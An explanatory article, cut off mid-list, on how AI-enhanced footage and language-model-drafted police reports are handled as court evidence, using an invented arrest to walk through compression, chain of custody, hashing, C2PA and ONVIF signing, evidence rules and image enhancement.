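# AI-processed footage and machine-drafted reports as evidence in official proceedings

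## How footage and reports become evidence, and where AI enters

Video evidence is footage that a party presents to a court or another official body to show what happened. Most of it comes from police body cameras, surveillance systems and phones. A police report is an officer's written account of an incident. Software can now brighten, steady, enlarge and summarise recorded footage, and language models (programs that produce text by predicting which words are likely to come next) draft some police reports, usually from a transcript of body-camera audio. Courts have always had to ask whether evidence is authentic and credible, but trained models create a newer difficulty because they can add things that were never in front of the camera.

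Body cameras are close to universal in American policing. *Adopting and Implementing Body-Worn Cameras* (Henry, Rojek and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 survey in which 91.6 per cent of 699 responding agencies had them, compared with 47 per cent of departments in 2016 and 62 per cent in 2020. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because only 28 per cent of the agencies approached replied and those with cameras may have been more willing to answer. How often video turns up in criminal cases is less certain. The usual figure, about 80 per cent, is a 2016 US Justice Department estimate, which *Video's Day in Court*, a report from the Visual Evidence Lab at the University of Colorado Boulder, still uses. It predates much of the growth in body cameras and is more likely too low now than too high. *Learning About Police Bias* (Harrington and Shaffer, 2026) cites a study of Chicago in which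 93 per cent of arrests had footage from at least one arresting officer. AI tools for reviewing footage are much rarer, and only 20 agencies in the 2025 survey, about 3 per cent, had adopted any.

### One arrest, two recordings

In this invented case, Officer Ames answers a call at 11.40 on a November night about a man trying door handles on a shopping street in an American city. She stops Daniel Reed outside a closed pharmacy and takes hold of his arm. He pulls away, they struggle for nine seconds, and Ames brings him to the ground. Ames says Reed punched her in the shoulder, while Reed says he lost his footing and threw out a hand.

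Ames wears a camera on her chest. For most of the nine seconds its lens is against Reed's dark coat, so the picture is nearly black. The sound is better, with traffic, shouting, and a sentence from Reed that is probably "I'm not fighting you". A bystander films from across the road, twenty metres away, holding her phone unsteadily. Her video shows both people, but Reed's fist is only about eight pixels wide. The prosecutor charges Reed with resisting arrest and assaulting an officer, and the case depends on what his hand did and whether he said "not".

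### What the camera keeps

A camera sensor is a grid of millions of light-sensitive cells. Each cell usually sits behind a red, green or blue filter and measures only light of that colour. A picture needs all three colours at every point, so the camera's processor estimates the two missing values at each cell from the cells around it. Two-thirds of the colour values in an ordinary digital image are therefore estimates. At night the processor also amplifies the weak signal along with its random speckle, smooths away the speckle and some real texture, and sharpens the remaining edges. Many recent phones also merge several exposures or run a trained model over the picture to reduce noise. A trained model may therefore have shaped the bystander's video before any file existed.

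Compression discards most of the data in a video. One second of high-definition video at 30 frames a second takes up about 187 megabytes before compression. At 8 megabits a second, an ordinary rate, the compressed file stores that second in 1 megabyte. The encoder (the part of the camera's software that writes the file) saves a complete picture only occasionally. For the frames between, it stores instructions to copy blocks of pixels from a neighbouring frame, shift them a little and apply a small correction. It also rounds off fine variations in brightness and colour within each block. Few viewers notice this in daylight footage, but in a dark scene the rounding can merge a sleeve, a hand and the wall behind them into one flat patch. A lawyer who freezes a phone video at the moment of an alleged punch may be looking at pixels that the encoder copied from an earlier frame and corrected too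 coarsely to show a fist.

Frame rate also limits what footage shows. At 30 frames a second, a hand moving at five metres a second travels about 17 centimetres between frames, and in dim light the longer exposure blurs it. Surveillance systems often record fewer frames to save storage space. Stirm Group, a firm that publishes guidance on digital video evidence, warns that at one to five frames a second a camera may miss a punch and give a skewed impression of movement.

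The result is the original recording, the file as the camera wrote it, before any export, conversion or processing. It is the best record anyone will have of those nine seconds, but it is incomplete. Ames's camera points away from her, so it shows little of what she did. Viewers can also misjudge what the footage shows. Research reviewed by the Visual Evidence Lab found that jurors interpret an officer's action differently when they watch it from a body camera than from a dashboard camera, and that slow motion makes an action look more deliberate. A prosecutor who plays the struggle at quarter speed may therefore change what the jury believes about Reed's intent without altering a single pixel.

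No program can later recover from the file what the sensor never measured or the encoder discarded. Conventional processing adjusts brightness or contrast, crops, or resizes by a fixed published formula, using only the recorded data. It might make Reed's hand distinguishable from the wall if the file still holds the difference. AI enhancement uses a model trained on other images and can add detail that the recording does not determine. For example, where the phone stored eight grey pixels, the model may draw knuckles based on images of other people's hands.

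### From the street to a plea

At the end of the shift, Ames docks her camera. In most agencies, the file then uploads to a commercial cloud service. Of the agencies Henry and colleagues surveyed, 68.5 per cent share footage with prosecutors through a cloud system, and 43.1 per cent download it and hand it over physically. Software may convert the file and compress it again at each export. The bystander may send her video through a messaging app, which will usually shrink it.

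Ames then has to write a report. She might type it from memory, perhaps after watching the footage, or use a product such as Draft One, from the body-camera maker Axon. Draft One transcribes the audio and has a language model turn the transcript into a narrative for her to edit and sign. If the transcript drops the "not" from "I'm not fighting you," the statement becomes an admission. The report she signs is a machine-drafted report, and the text before she edits it is the first draft.

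That report affects decisions before any trial. In most cases, according to Harrington and Shaffer, prosecutors rely on the officer's report when they decide what to do with an arrest. The judge who sets bail, often within a day or two, may have little beyond the charge, Reed's criminal record and an officer's written account. Police text has a similar role elsewhere. In England and Wales, according to *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026), police decide the less serious charges and the Crown Prosecution Service the more serious ones. Both ask whether the reliable evidence that a court would admit gives a realistic prospect of conviction, and whether a prosecution serves the public interest. Police prepare a summary of the case before that decision, and if the defendant pleads guilty, the summary forms the basis of the prosecution. Calder and colleagues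 point out that a detail invented by a language model can make a weak case look strong enough to charge, or wreck a strong one if the defence finds it and uses it to discredit the witness.

Video acts as a check on the written account. Harrington and Shaffer linked a survey of 203 North Carolina prosecutors to 505,787 of their cases and compared places that adopted body cameras earlier with those that adopted them later. After cameras arrived, incarceration rates for Black residents fell by 10.5 per cent, with no significant change for white residents. Only about a sixth of the effect came from changes in arrests, and the rest came from charging, dismissal and sentencing. Prosecutors may have compared reports with footage and corrected for discrepancies, or officers may have written more accurately because they knew someone could check. The data do not show which explanation is right. Either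 way, the check works best when the report and the recording are separate accounts. A report first drafted from the camera's audio will tend to agree with that audio, apart from transcription errors, so the agreement proves less than it did when officers wrote from memory.

A second study is more relevant to an arrest like Reed's. The American Society of Criminology's *Evidence From Body-Worn Cameras Has Significant Effects On Prosecutorial Decision Making, Outcomes* (2026) summarises an analysis by Kevin Petersen and colleagues of nearly 30,000 Baltimore cases. Body-camera evidence affected how often prosecutors declined cases and how often defendants pleaded guilty. The effects were among the strongest for crimes against officers and for arrests in which police had witnessed the offence. The researchers knew that footage existed but not whether a prosecutor had watched it.

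Few of these cases reach a jury. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guilty Pleas and Trials by Type of Crime* lists 66,662 federal cases for fiscal year 2025, of which 97.7 per cent ended in a guilty plea and 2.3 per cent in a trial. Immigration cases almost never go to trial, and without them the trial share is 3.6 per cent. For assault it is 10.2 per cent. The table covers only people sentenced in federal courts, and a prosecutor would normally bring a case like Reed's in a state court. *Body Cameras and Adjudication* (Robertson, McCluskey and colleagues, 2024) notes that most criminal cases end in pleas or dismissals. So it is mostly a prosecutor, a defence lawyer and the defendant who weigh the footage and the report, as they negotiate, and often no judge rules on whether the software worked properly.

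If Reed does go to trial, perhaps a year later, Ames may reread her report to refresh her memory. Rule 612 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, on which most states model their own codes, covers this use. If a witness consults a writing while testifying, the other side may inspect it, question her about it and put the relevant parts in evidence. If she consulted it beforehand, the other side may do so only if the judge decides that justice requires it.

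### What the judge decides

The party that offers an item of evidence, called its proponent, must show that it is admissible. Authentication means showing that the item is what the proponent says it is. Rule 901(a) requires evidence "sufficient to support a finding" to that effect (Grimm, Capra and Joseph, 2017, *Authenticating Digital Evidence*). Testimony from a witness with knowledge can be enough, such as a bystander testifying that the video is the one she shot.

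Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. Both videos easily meet this test. Rule 403 lets the judge exclude relevant evidence when the danger of unfair prejudice, of confusing the issues or of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. Unfair prejudice means a pull towards deciding on an improper basis, such as anger, and not merely that the evidence hurts one side. The word "substantially" favours admission. An enhanced clip in which Reed's hand looks plainly like a fist is a natural candidate for exclusion, because jurors may trust it for a clarity that the phone never recorded. In England and Wales, section 78 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 gives courts a comparable power over prosecution evidence, based on the fairness of the proceedings.

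Hearsay is a statement that someone made outside the current trial and that a party offers as proof that it is true. Courts generally keep it out unless an exception applies, because the jury has not seen the speaker cross-examined. The pictures in a video are not statements, but the words on its soundtrack can be. The prosecutor may play Reed's words against him, since the rules exempt an opposing party's own statements. If Reed wants the jury to hear "I'm not fighting you" as proof that he was not fighting, his lawyer needs an exception, such as the one for remarks made under the stress of a startling event.

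Ames's report is hearsay too when the prosecutor offers it to prove the punch, and in criminal cases the exception for public records does not cover what police officers observed. If she can no longer remember the events well enough to testify fully, a lawyer may read the report to the jury, provided that she made or adopted it while her memory was fresh and that it accurately reflects what she knew. A machine-drafted report may not meet that last condition, because a sentence that the model supplied and Ames overlooked does not reflect anything she knew. The hearsay rules also fit a machine's own output badly, because they define a statement as a person's assertion. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the judicial body that drafts changes to the federal rules, thinks the hearsay rules probably do not apply to AI output, because their remedy is cross-examination and nobody can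 cross-examine a program.

Courts use a reliability test to decide whether a technical method can be trusted. Under the older test, from *Frye v. United States* (1923), a case about a forerunner of the lie detector, the judge asks whether the relevant scientific field generally accepts the method. New York, Illinois and Washington are among the states that still use this test, and a Washington judge applied it in 2024 to bar an AI-enhanced video in *State v. Puloka*. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to examine the method themselves and weigh several factors: whether it can be and has been tested, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it errs, what standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it. Rule 702 now sets the federal test. The party offering expert testimony must show that the testimony more likely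 than not will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case.

### Genuine file, reliable method

Whether a file is genuine and whether the method used to process it is reliable are separate questions, though arguments about AI and video often confuse them. Suppose the prosecutor has the bystander's video enlarged by an AI tool. Everyone may agree that the phone video is genuine and that the enlarged clip came from it, without knowing whether the tool drew the fist. A forger could also invent a struggle and then sharpen the fake clip with a reliable formula.

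The standards of proof also differ. In December 2025 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) called the authenticity standard "a mild one", met if a reasonable person could believe that the item is what its proponent says it is. Under Rule 702, the judge must find it more likely than not that the evidence is reliable, and according to the committee's draft guidance on machine output, meeting the lower standard is not enough for admission. Authenticity and reliability are confused partly because of the wording of the rules. One way to authenticate an item under Rule 901(b) is to show that a process or system "produces an accurate result", which is a claim about reliability. The committee considered this provision an odd fit but left it in place for now.

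The committee has drafted a stricter authenticity rule for suspected deepfakes, meaning fabricated recordings that pass as real. If the opponent produces enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI was used to fabricate an item, the proponent would have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic. The committee has held the draft back because it is not yet convinced that parties often offer deepfakes in federal court, or that judges need a new rule to handle them. AI enhancement of a real recording raises questions of reliability far more often than questions of forgery, since the proponent normally admits that software worked on the file.

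An error in a machine-drafted report can get through both inquiries. Ames authenticates the report by confirming that she signed it. Because the jury normally hears her testimony rather than the report, the prosecutor offers no software output to which the judge could apply Rule 702. If the first draft described a punch that the recording does not support, and Ames read it often enough to remember one, she repeats the error in court as eyewitness testimony. Reed's lawyer can cross-examine her about it, but whether the judge examines the drafting software depends on whether anyone knows to ask.

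## Preserving the original recording and proving where it came from

An expert has to compare the output with the original recording to find out whether an AI tool added a fist to a video or a drafting program dropped a word. That is possible only if somebody kept the original file and can show that it is the right one. Police and forensic examiners have a routine for this that long predates AI. Some cameras now also add a digital signature, which lets a viewer check whether the footage has changed since the camera recorded it.

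### Securing the file and logging what happens to it

The routine runs in a fixed order: secure the original, compute its hash, work only on a copy, and log every access and change.

Securing the original means obtaining it and keeping it from being deleted or overwritten. Police storage systems usually erase footage after a set period, so someone has to mark Officer Ames's recording as evidence before then. An investigator should copy the bystander's video directly from her phone rather than accept it through a messaging app. Shop surveillance systems often record over their oldest footage within weeks, so an investigator has to reach the pharmacy in time and export the video in the recorder's own format.

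The investigator then computes a hash, a short number that changes if any bit of the file changes. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. A small edit to a long video changes the hash just as completely, and the chance that two different files share a hash by accident is negligible.

Next, the investigator makes a working copy, hashes it to confirm that it matches the original, and puts the original in read-only storage. Analysts and lawyers open only the copy, because even an honest person who saves a video again from an editing program will usually recompress it.

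The log records who handled each file, when, and what they did. Lawyers call this history the chain of custody. An entry for processing should also name the program, its version and its settings, so that another expert can repeat the step if the vendor still supplies that version. In the invented case of Daniel Reed, the log might begin like this:

| Time | Person | Entry | Hash begins |
|---|---|---|---|
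| 12 Nov, 07.05 | Officer Ames | Docks camera, which uploads its file | 7c1e90d4 |
| 12 Nov, 10.20 | Detective Shaw | Copies bystander's video from her phone by cable | 3fa2b861 |
| 12 Nov, 10.26 | Detective Shaw | Makes a working copy of the bystander's video | 3fa2b861 |
| 3 Dec, 14.05 | Analyst Lind | Sharpens the working copy, notes program, version and settings, saves a new file | e85b07c9 |

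The sharpened video has its own hash because it is a different file. The log connects it to the video from the phone.

### What a matching hash shows

In April the prosecutor sends Reed's lawyer a copy of the bystander's video. The lawyer's expert computes the hash, and all 64 characters match Shaw's entry. The lawyer therefore has, bit for bit, the file that Shaw copied on 12 November. If anyone had trimmed the clip or altered a frame since then, the hashes would differ.

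The match shows only that the file has not changed since Shaw computed the hash. Nearly eleven hours passed between the arrest and the copying, and the hash cannot reveal any edit the bystander might have made overnight. Nor does it show who filmed the video, when, or whether the phone's noise reduction changed the shape of Reed's hand. The check also depends on nobody having tampered with the log, since someone able to replace both the stored video and the logged number could make an altered file match. Shaw can guard against this by giving the number early on to someone outside the police, such as the defence.

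A hash mismatch does not prove tampering. The hash changes if the prosecutor's office converts the video so that it will play in court, even though viewers could not tell the difference. The log should record the conversion. If it does not, the expert has to compare the two videos frame by frame.

Since December 2017, Rule 902(14) of the Federal Rules of Evidence has allowed a party to authenticate a digital copy with a written certificate from a qualified person, normally someone who compared the hashes, instead of calling that person to testify. The other side must receive notice and a fair chance to challenge the certificate. Because the certificate covers only the copying, the prosecutor would still need the bystander, or some other evidence, to establish what the video shows.

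### Signing at capture

A digital signature can protect the hours before anyone computes a hash. It works as follows:

1. The maker puts a private key, a long secret number, into a protected chip in the camera. The chip can sign data with the key but is designed never to release it. The maker also issues a certificate linking a matching public key to that camera.
2. During recording, the camera hashes the video, and the chip uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash.
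3. The camera writes the signature and the certificate into the file.
4. Later, a checking program hashes the video again and uses the public key to test whether the signature fits. If anyone has changed the signed data, the test fails.
5. The program traces the certificate to the organisation that issued it and looks for that organisation on a trust list, a list of issuers that the program accepts.

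Anyone can compute a new hash for an altered video, but a valid signature requires the private key. Without the trust list, however, a forger could generate a new pair of keys, sign a fabricated video with them and pass the signature test.

For surveillance cameras, the main open standard comes from ONVIF, an industry body whose specifications let cameras and recording software from different makers work together. ONVIF's *Media Signing Specification* (2026) covers H.264 and H.265, two widely used compression formats. The camera hashes the complete picture that opens each group of frames. For each later frame in the group, it appends the frame's hash to the opening picture's hash and hashes the pair. It then hashes all these combined hashes together, adds the hash of the previous group's opening picture, and signs the result.

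Altering an opening picture invalidates the number for every frame in its group, and cutting out a whole group breaks the link between the groups on either side. A checking program returns one of four results: authentic, authentic with missing parts, not authentic, or not signed. Missing parts do not necessarily mean tampering, because a poor network connection can also lose frames.

The specification excludes audio, so a signature would not protect spoken words such as "I'm not fighting you". It also excludes some decoding settings that can affect the picture. The end of an exported clip may be unsigned if the export stopped before the camera had written a signature for it. Anyone can remove the signatures without affecting playback, and a check would then show the video as unsigned, like one from a camera that never signed. ONVIF supplies no trust list, so users must obtain each maker's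 top-level certificate from a source they trust.

The scheme is also new. ONVIF (2026) published a release candidate, a near-final version for testing, on 26 August and expected to finish the standard by the end of the year. Manufacturers can claim conformance only once it is final, according to ONVIF's *Media Signing Add-on*.

### Which body cameras sign

At least one maker, Axis, already signs body-camera footage. Its *Protecting body worn camera evidence, from capture to courtroom* says that the company's body cameras, including the W120 and W102, sign video with a key held in a security component. Axis uses its own standard, which *Signed video* describes as placing signatures inside the H.264 or H.265 stream, an approach close to ONVIF's. The company has released its checking software as open source. A signature can show only that the footage came from a particular camera and has not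 changed since, although Axis says that body cameras "prove what actually happened". Signing the nine seconds that Ames's camera recorded of Reed's dark coat would not have made the nearly black picture any clearer.

Claims that police cameras use C2PA, a standard originally aimed at news and online media, need checking. *C2PA and eIDAS 2.0*, by Wagenpfeil, Kolenda and colleagues, describes a police body camera that signs a C2PA manifest as it records, but only as an illustration. The cameras it lists as supporting the standard are photography and film-making models from companies such as Sony and Leica. A lawyer cannot assume from a camera's brand that its footage is signed, and should ask the police department for the camera model, its software version and whether signing was switched on.

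### The C2PA manifest

An ONVIF signature no longer matches a video once someone edits and re-encodes it, even for a good reason. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) designed its standard to preserve a file's history through editing. The coalition's members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft, and its intended early users were news organisations that wanted to show readers how a photograph had changed before publication. A C2PA manifest is a signed record, attached to a media file, of where the file came from and what was done to it. Companies market these records as Content Credentials.

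Version 2.3 of C2PA's technical specification (2026) divides a manifest into three parts. Assertions are individual statements about details such as the camera model, the time or an edit. The claim lists those assertions and includes the information that ties them to the file. The signature covers the claim. One assertion must contain a hash of the file's content, so a checking program can detect changes to the pixels or, in an ordinary video file, the sound.

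Content Credentials record edits as a list of actions. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) requires the list to begin with "created" for a new file or "opened" for an existing one. Later actions can include cropping, editing and enhancing. Each entry can include the software used and the time, and a tool may add details of the AI model or mark the part of the frame the model changed.

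A separate label identifies AI material. One value means that a trained model created the whole file, and another means that a generative model augmented, corrected or enhanced it. An AI-sharpened recording of a real event should therefore get the enhancement value, but the same guide's sample code for an "enhanced" action uses the value for wholly generated media. A toolmaker who copied the sample could lead a hurried lawyer to think that AI had generated the whole recording.

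When someone exports an edited video, the program writes a new file and a new manifest with a new hash. The new manifest identifies the earlier file as its parent and can include the parent's manifest. A checking program can test whether the older manifest and its signature are intact, but it cannot test the older hash, because the pixels it describes are no longer in the file. Confirming that the older manifest matches its footage requires the parent file, so the original is still needed even when the signed history is complete.

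Security Today's *ONVIF, C2PA Announce Collaboration to Strengthen Trust in Digital Video* (2025) reported that ONVIF became a liaison member of C2PA in June 2025. ONVIF's *Partnering to Protect Global Video Authenticity Standards* (2025) describes the two standards as complementary, with the surveillance camera signing its frames and C2PA recording what happens to the video afterwards. The partners agreed to promote both methods, but ONVIF's announcement does not describe a single shared format. In it, ONVIF also claimed that signing at the source would "eliminate the need to prove the chain of custody". By August 2026 ONVIF was instead saying that media signing supplements chain-of-custody processes without replacing them. The later position is sounder, because a signature does not show who chose the clip or what the rest of the recording contained.

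### One sharpened video, two tools

Suppose the bystander's phone had signed her video with a C2PA manifest, and Lind sharpens the video with an AI tool that also writes manifests. When Reed's lawyer opens the result in a checking program, the newest manifest lists two actions, "opened" and "enhanced". The "enhanced" entry includes the tool's name and version, the time and an AI label. Below this manifest is the phone's own, which lists the "created" action, and both signatures are valid.

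The lawyer now knows that a model processed the clip, but not whether the model added the fist. To find out, the lawyer's expert needs the original video from the phone. The expert would first check the video's hash against the phone's manifest, then compare the video with the sharpened version frame by frame.

Now suppose Lind uses a tool that doesn't support C2PA. The tool will usually save a new file with no manifest, and the checking program will report that it found no Content Credentials, as it would for an ordinary phone video or a complete fabrication. If the tool instead copies the old manifest into the new file, the hash will not match, and the program will report a failed check without indicating whether somebody sharpened the picture or replaced it.

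A later edit can make the gap harder to notice. If a paralegal trims the sharpened clip in a program that does support C2PA, the program will record the trim and sign a new manifest. The signature will be valid, and the only edit listed will be the harmless trim. A careful reader will see that the parent file has no manifest, but won't find any mention of AI in the record.

An ONVIF signature would give much the same result with either tool. Sharpening re-encodes the video, so the signatures either disappear or stop matching.

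### Where provenance fails

A valid signature certifies that nobody has changed the metadata since signing, and it can identify the key. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that it does not certify that the statements in the metadata are true.

The most common problem is losing the manifest. Social media platforms routinely strip metadata or re-encode video, and one program that does not support C2PA is enough to break the chain. C2PA suggests storing a second copy in an online repository, where a viewer could find it using an invisible watermark in the picture or a fingerprint, which is a code computed from the picture's general appearance. This works only if someone stored the copy beforehand, which a bystander filming an arrest is unlikely to have done. Fingerprint searches also return near matches, so C2PA recommends that a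 person check the result.

A missing C2PA manifest shows nothing about whether a video is real. Epstein notes in *C2PA and media authentication* that only a handful of phone makers support the standard and that users have to switch it on before they film. Epstein works for Magnet Forensics, which sells a competing way of examining files, but C2PA's own guidance also describes metadata loss as common.

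A genuine camera can also sign footage of a false scene. If someone films a screen showing a fabricated fight, the signature correctly identifies the camera but does not indicate that it was filming a screen. Wagenpfeil and colleagues report that Sony's PXW-Z300 video camera embeds depth information along with the picture. An examiner who knows to check this information might detect a flat screen.

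In 2025 the photographer Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how he put the picture into a Nikon image file and used the camera's multiple-exposure mode. The camera signed the result with its own key, so Horshack did not need to steal one. Nikon suspended the signing service and announced that it would invalidate the certificates already issued. However, the standard checking tools did not look for cancelled certificates unless the user changed a setting.

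The same weakness would help a thief who extracted a private key, since forged files would still pass the check after the maker cancelled the certificate. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, found that C2PA makes the cancellation check optional, partly to protect privacy. Months after Nikon cancelled the camera's certificate, one approved checking tool still accepted Horshack's signature and another rejected it, but neither reported the cancellation.

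Golaszewski and colleagues, whose team includes researchers from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and the US National Security Agency, found other faults that matter in court. An outside service can add a timestamp to a C2PA signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the stamp, so someone can replace it with another. An honest service stamps only the current time, so a replacement would normally make a recording look newer than it is. For example, footage of an earlier quarrel could pass for footage of the night in question.

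Credentials can also expire. One image from a pilot scheme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed its credential check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Under C2PA's specification, trusted timestamps keep old signatures checkable, but only if the signer included one. Since a trial may come a year or more after an arrest, examiners should check credentials when they receive a file and log the result.

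Golaszewski and colleagues concluded that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for legal evidence. Their objections are strongest where a manifest is the main proof of origin, and weaker where it only supports a witness and a careful log. They report that version 2.3 of the specification and Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone include some of their suggested changes. Version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of the remaining suggestions.

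Wagenpfeil and colleagues are more optimistic because of the European Union's revised eIDAS Regulation on digital identity. Under it, courts presume that a timestamp from a supervised, "qualified" provider is accurate unless someone proves otherwise, and every member state must recognise it. They propose attaching these timestamps to C2PA manifests. The presumption would help prove when a signature existed, but it would be less useful if someone could replace the timestamp with a genuine one from a later date.

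Tools may also describe their edits wrongly. A program might record AI sharpening as an ordinary human edit, either through a programming mistake or because its developer wanted to avoid an awkward label, and its signature would still be valid. C2PA (2025) explains that its specifications set requirements for the tools but do not define how developers implement them. The coalition runs a certification programme, but Golaszewski and colleagues found that it relies largely on what companies report about their own products and does not include inspecting the source code.

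A manifest can contain the camera's details, a thumbnail and the exact location, which a bystander who has filmed a police officer may not want to hand over or publish. C2PA lets users redact statements from earlier manifests. The Pixel 10 Pro instead leaves the location outside the signed part of the file, so that a user can remove it without breaking the signature. Golaszewski and colleagues exploited this to insert a false location, and an approved checking tool displayed it without warning. The researchers suggest that C2PA require an additional signature for each redaction, which would let users remove locations safely.

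### C2PA in court

Lawyers have had little practice with any of this. Starling Lab, a research centre at Stanford University, works on authenticating digital records. Its *Training British Barristers in Interrogating Authenticated Digital Evidence* (2025) describes a mock hearing on 19 July 2025 in which six barristers, three on each side, questioned an expert for about four hours. In the fictional case, prosecutors accused a pilot of bombing a site in Yemen and returning to strike the rescuers, while the pilot admitted only a single, earlier strike. One video had two manifests. A Sony camera wrote one at capture, and a group of investigative journalists later added the other to record that it had verified the footage.

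The questions kept returning to how easily someone can remove C2PA data and how hard it is to obtain a signing certificate. Asking about the lack of a detailed check of the journalists' certificate in the case papers would have revealed more. The Starling Lab expert had deliberately left that gap for the defence to find, but time was short and the questioning stayed close to the written reports. The two manifests should also be treated differently, because the camera's is an automatic record, while the journalists' is an opinion from people whom nobody had cross-examined. A real court might exclude the journalists' manifest as hearsay.

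Starling Lab called C2PA "presently untested in judicial settings", and no court appears to have ruled on it since. Recent disputes about video have depended on witnesses. In January 2026, according to FindLaw, the Iowa Court of Appeals upheld the use of a video in *State v. Amyda* because the victim recognised her own body, clothing and room, despite the defendant's unsupported suggestion of a deepfake. A month later, New York's highest court held that video clips in a child-abuse case had not been properly authenticated. Bond, Schoeneck & King's *New York's Highest Court Grapples with Video Evidence* reports the majority's concern that the alleged abuser, who had supposedly made the clips, had not given evidence.

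If manifests reach juries, they could also harm people whose footage has none. Starling Lab (2026) warns that lawyers may teach jurors to distrust any video without credentials. Cameras that write credentials can cost $9,000, so this distrust would most affect people who filmed with an ordinary phone and who may already struggle to be believed.

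## Sharpening, enlarging and stabilising footage

An intact original may still be too dark, small or shaky to show what happened, so an analyst processes a working copy. The reliability of the result depends on the operation. An AI enhancer can add a fist to the end of Reed's sleeve in the bystander's video, which brightening cannot do. Enlarging by formula, combining frames, steadying the picture and inserting frames fall between these two, roughly in order of increasing risk.

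### Brightness, contrast and sharpening

A digital picture stores brightness as numbers, usually from 0 for black to 255 for white. Brightening adds to those numbers or multiplies them, and raising the contrast spreads them apart. Suppose most pixels in Ames's footage of the struggle lie between 4 and 12. Multiplying by 20 spreads them from 80 to 240. If the camera recorded a seam in Reed's coat as 6 and the cloth beside it as 8, a viewer can now see the seam. If the encoder rounded both to 7, they will still be equal after any multiplication.

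The same step pushes every value of 13 or more past 255. The software caps them all at 255, so a lit window and the white sign next to it merge. The *Image Processing Guidelines* of the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), whose members include federal, state and local police agencies, illustrate a milder loss of detail. Bringing out the shadows and highlights of a photograph flattens the tones in between, and bringing out the middle tones flattens the shadows and highlights. Brightening also amplifies noise and the faint grid of compression blocks, which a viewer can mistake for the edge of an object. Another analyst who applies the same numbers to the same footage will get the same pixels.

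Sharpening exaggerates differences between neighbouring pixels. A typical filter subtracts the local average from each pixel and adds the difference back. In a row of pixels with values 100, 100, 120 and 120, a filter using a three-pixel average changes the middle two to about 93 and 127, so a step of 20 grows to 33. The edge looks crisper, but it now has a dark line on one side and a bright line on the other that the camera never recorded. The filter also sharpens the borders of compression blocks, so heavily compressed footage can look worse. The formula is fixed, so the result can be repeated if the analyst notes the filter's strength and radius.

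### Enlarging by formula

Enlarging a picture creates new pixels, and a resizing formula sets their values from nearby recorded pixels. SWGDE's *Fundamentals of Resizing Imagery and Considerations for Legal Proceedings* (2022) describes three common formulas.

Nearest-neighbour resizing copies the closest recorded pixel, so doubling a row of 0, 200 gives 0, 0, 200, 200. It introduces no new values, but it makes curves look jagged. Bilinear resizing takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixels, so the same row becomes 0, 50, 150, 200 and the edge blurs. Bicubic resizing uses sixteen pixels and gives some of them negative weight, which keeps edges firmer but can overshoot. In a row of 200, 200, 200, 0, a common version puts about 212 midway between the second and third pixels, brighter than any recorded pixel in the row, and viewers see this overshoot as a pale halo.

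For small objects, such as something in a person's hand, SWGDE suggests nearest-neighbour resizing, because its visible squares show how few pixels the camera recorded. Reed's eight-pixel fist, enlarged four times, would be a patch about eight squares across. But Zjalic and Lamfers write in *Super-Resolution* that once the edges of the squares become visible, people see the squares as separate parts of the picture and lose the overall shape. Bilinear or bicubic resizing works better for larger objects, such as a car wheel, whose roundness matters more than its exact boundary.

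When footage is enlarged ten times in width and height, one recorded pixel covers 100 pixels on the screen, so one bad value becomes a conspicuous block. At factors such as 2.5, nearest-neighbour software makes some pixels wider than others, so SWGDE recommends even steps such as 200 per cent. In *Rodd v. Raritan Radiologic Associates*, a 2004 New Jersey case about medical films, experts for both sides had trouble reading heavily magnified images in which sharp details had blurred.

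Another analyst can reproduce all three methods, though programs differ slightly in the weights they give to neighbouring pixels. Footage may also be resized a second time unintentionally, because televisions, phones and video players resize pictures to fit the screen, often without indicating it. At Kyle Rittenhouse's trial in Wisconsin in 2021, the judge stopped prosecutors from using an iPad to zoom in on footage until someone could explain how the device added pixels.

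### What one frame cannot give back

No resizing formula restores lost detail. Suppose a sharper camera would have recorded four pixels where the bystander's phone recorded one, and the phone's pixel holds their average, 100. The four values may have been 100, 100, 100, 100, which is plain grey cloth, or 0, 200, 0, 200, which is stripes. The file contains 100 in both cases. A program given only that number must produce the same output for both, so its output will be wrong for at least one of them.

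Several frames can sometimes recover detail that a single frame loses, because a shaking hand moves the pixel grid slightly across the scene. Suppose the four values were 0, 0, 200, 200, with more 200s beyond them. The first frame averages them to 100. If the phone then moves by one fine pixel, the next frame averages 0, 200, 200, 200 and records 150. Plain grey cloth would have given 100 both times. Given the distance the picture moved, software can combine the two readings to locate the edge. But stripes that keep alternating between 0 and 200 average 100 wherever the grid falls, so no number of frames would reveal them.

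Averaging frames reduces random noise by a factor of the square root of the number of frames. If speckle typically shifts a pixel's brightness by 20 levels, averaging 16 frames cuts the shift to about 5. Averaging helps less with compressed video, because the encoder copies blocks, errors included, from one frame to the next.

Combining frames works only on things that stay still or that the software can align. Sixteen frames of the bystander's video span about half a second. Combining them can clean up the sign above the pharmacy, but Reed's hand moves enough in that time to smear across the picture. An analyst can reproduce the result from a list of the frames used and the alignment settings.

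### Stabilisation

Stabilisation shifts and warps frames so that the picture looks as though someone had held the camera steadily. Most programs work in four steps:

1. The program finds distinctive points, such as corners of windows or letters on a sign, and matches them from one frame to the next. It then calculates the shift, rotation and change of scale that best explain how most of the points moved, and discards points that moved differently, such as those on a passing car.
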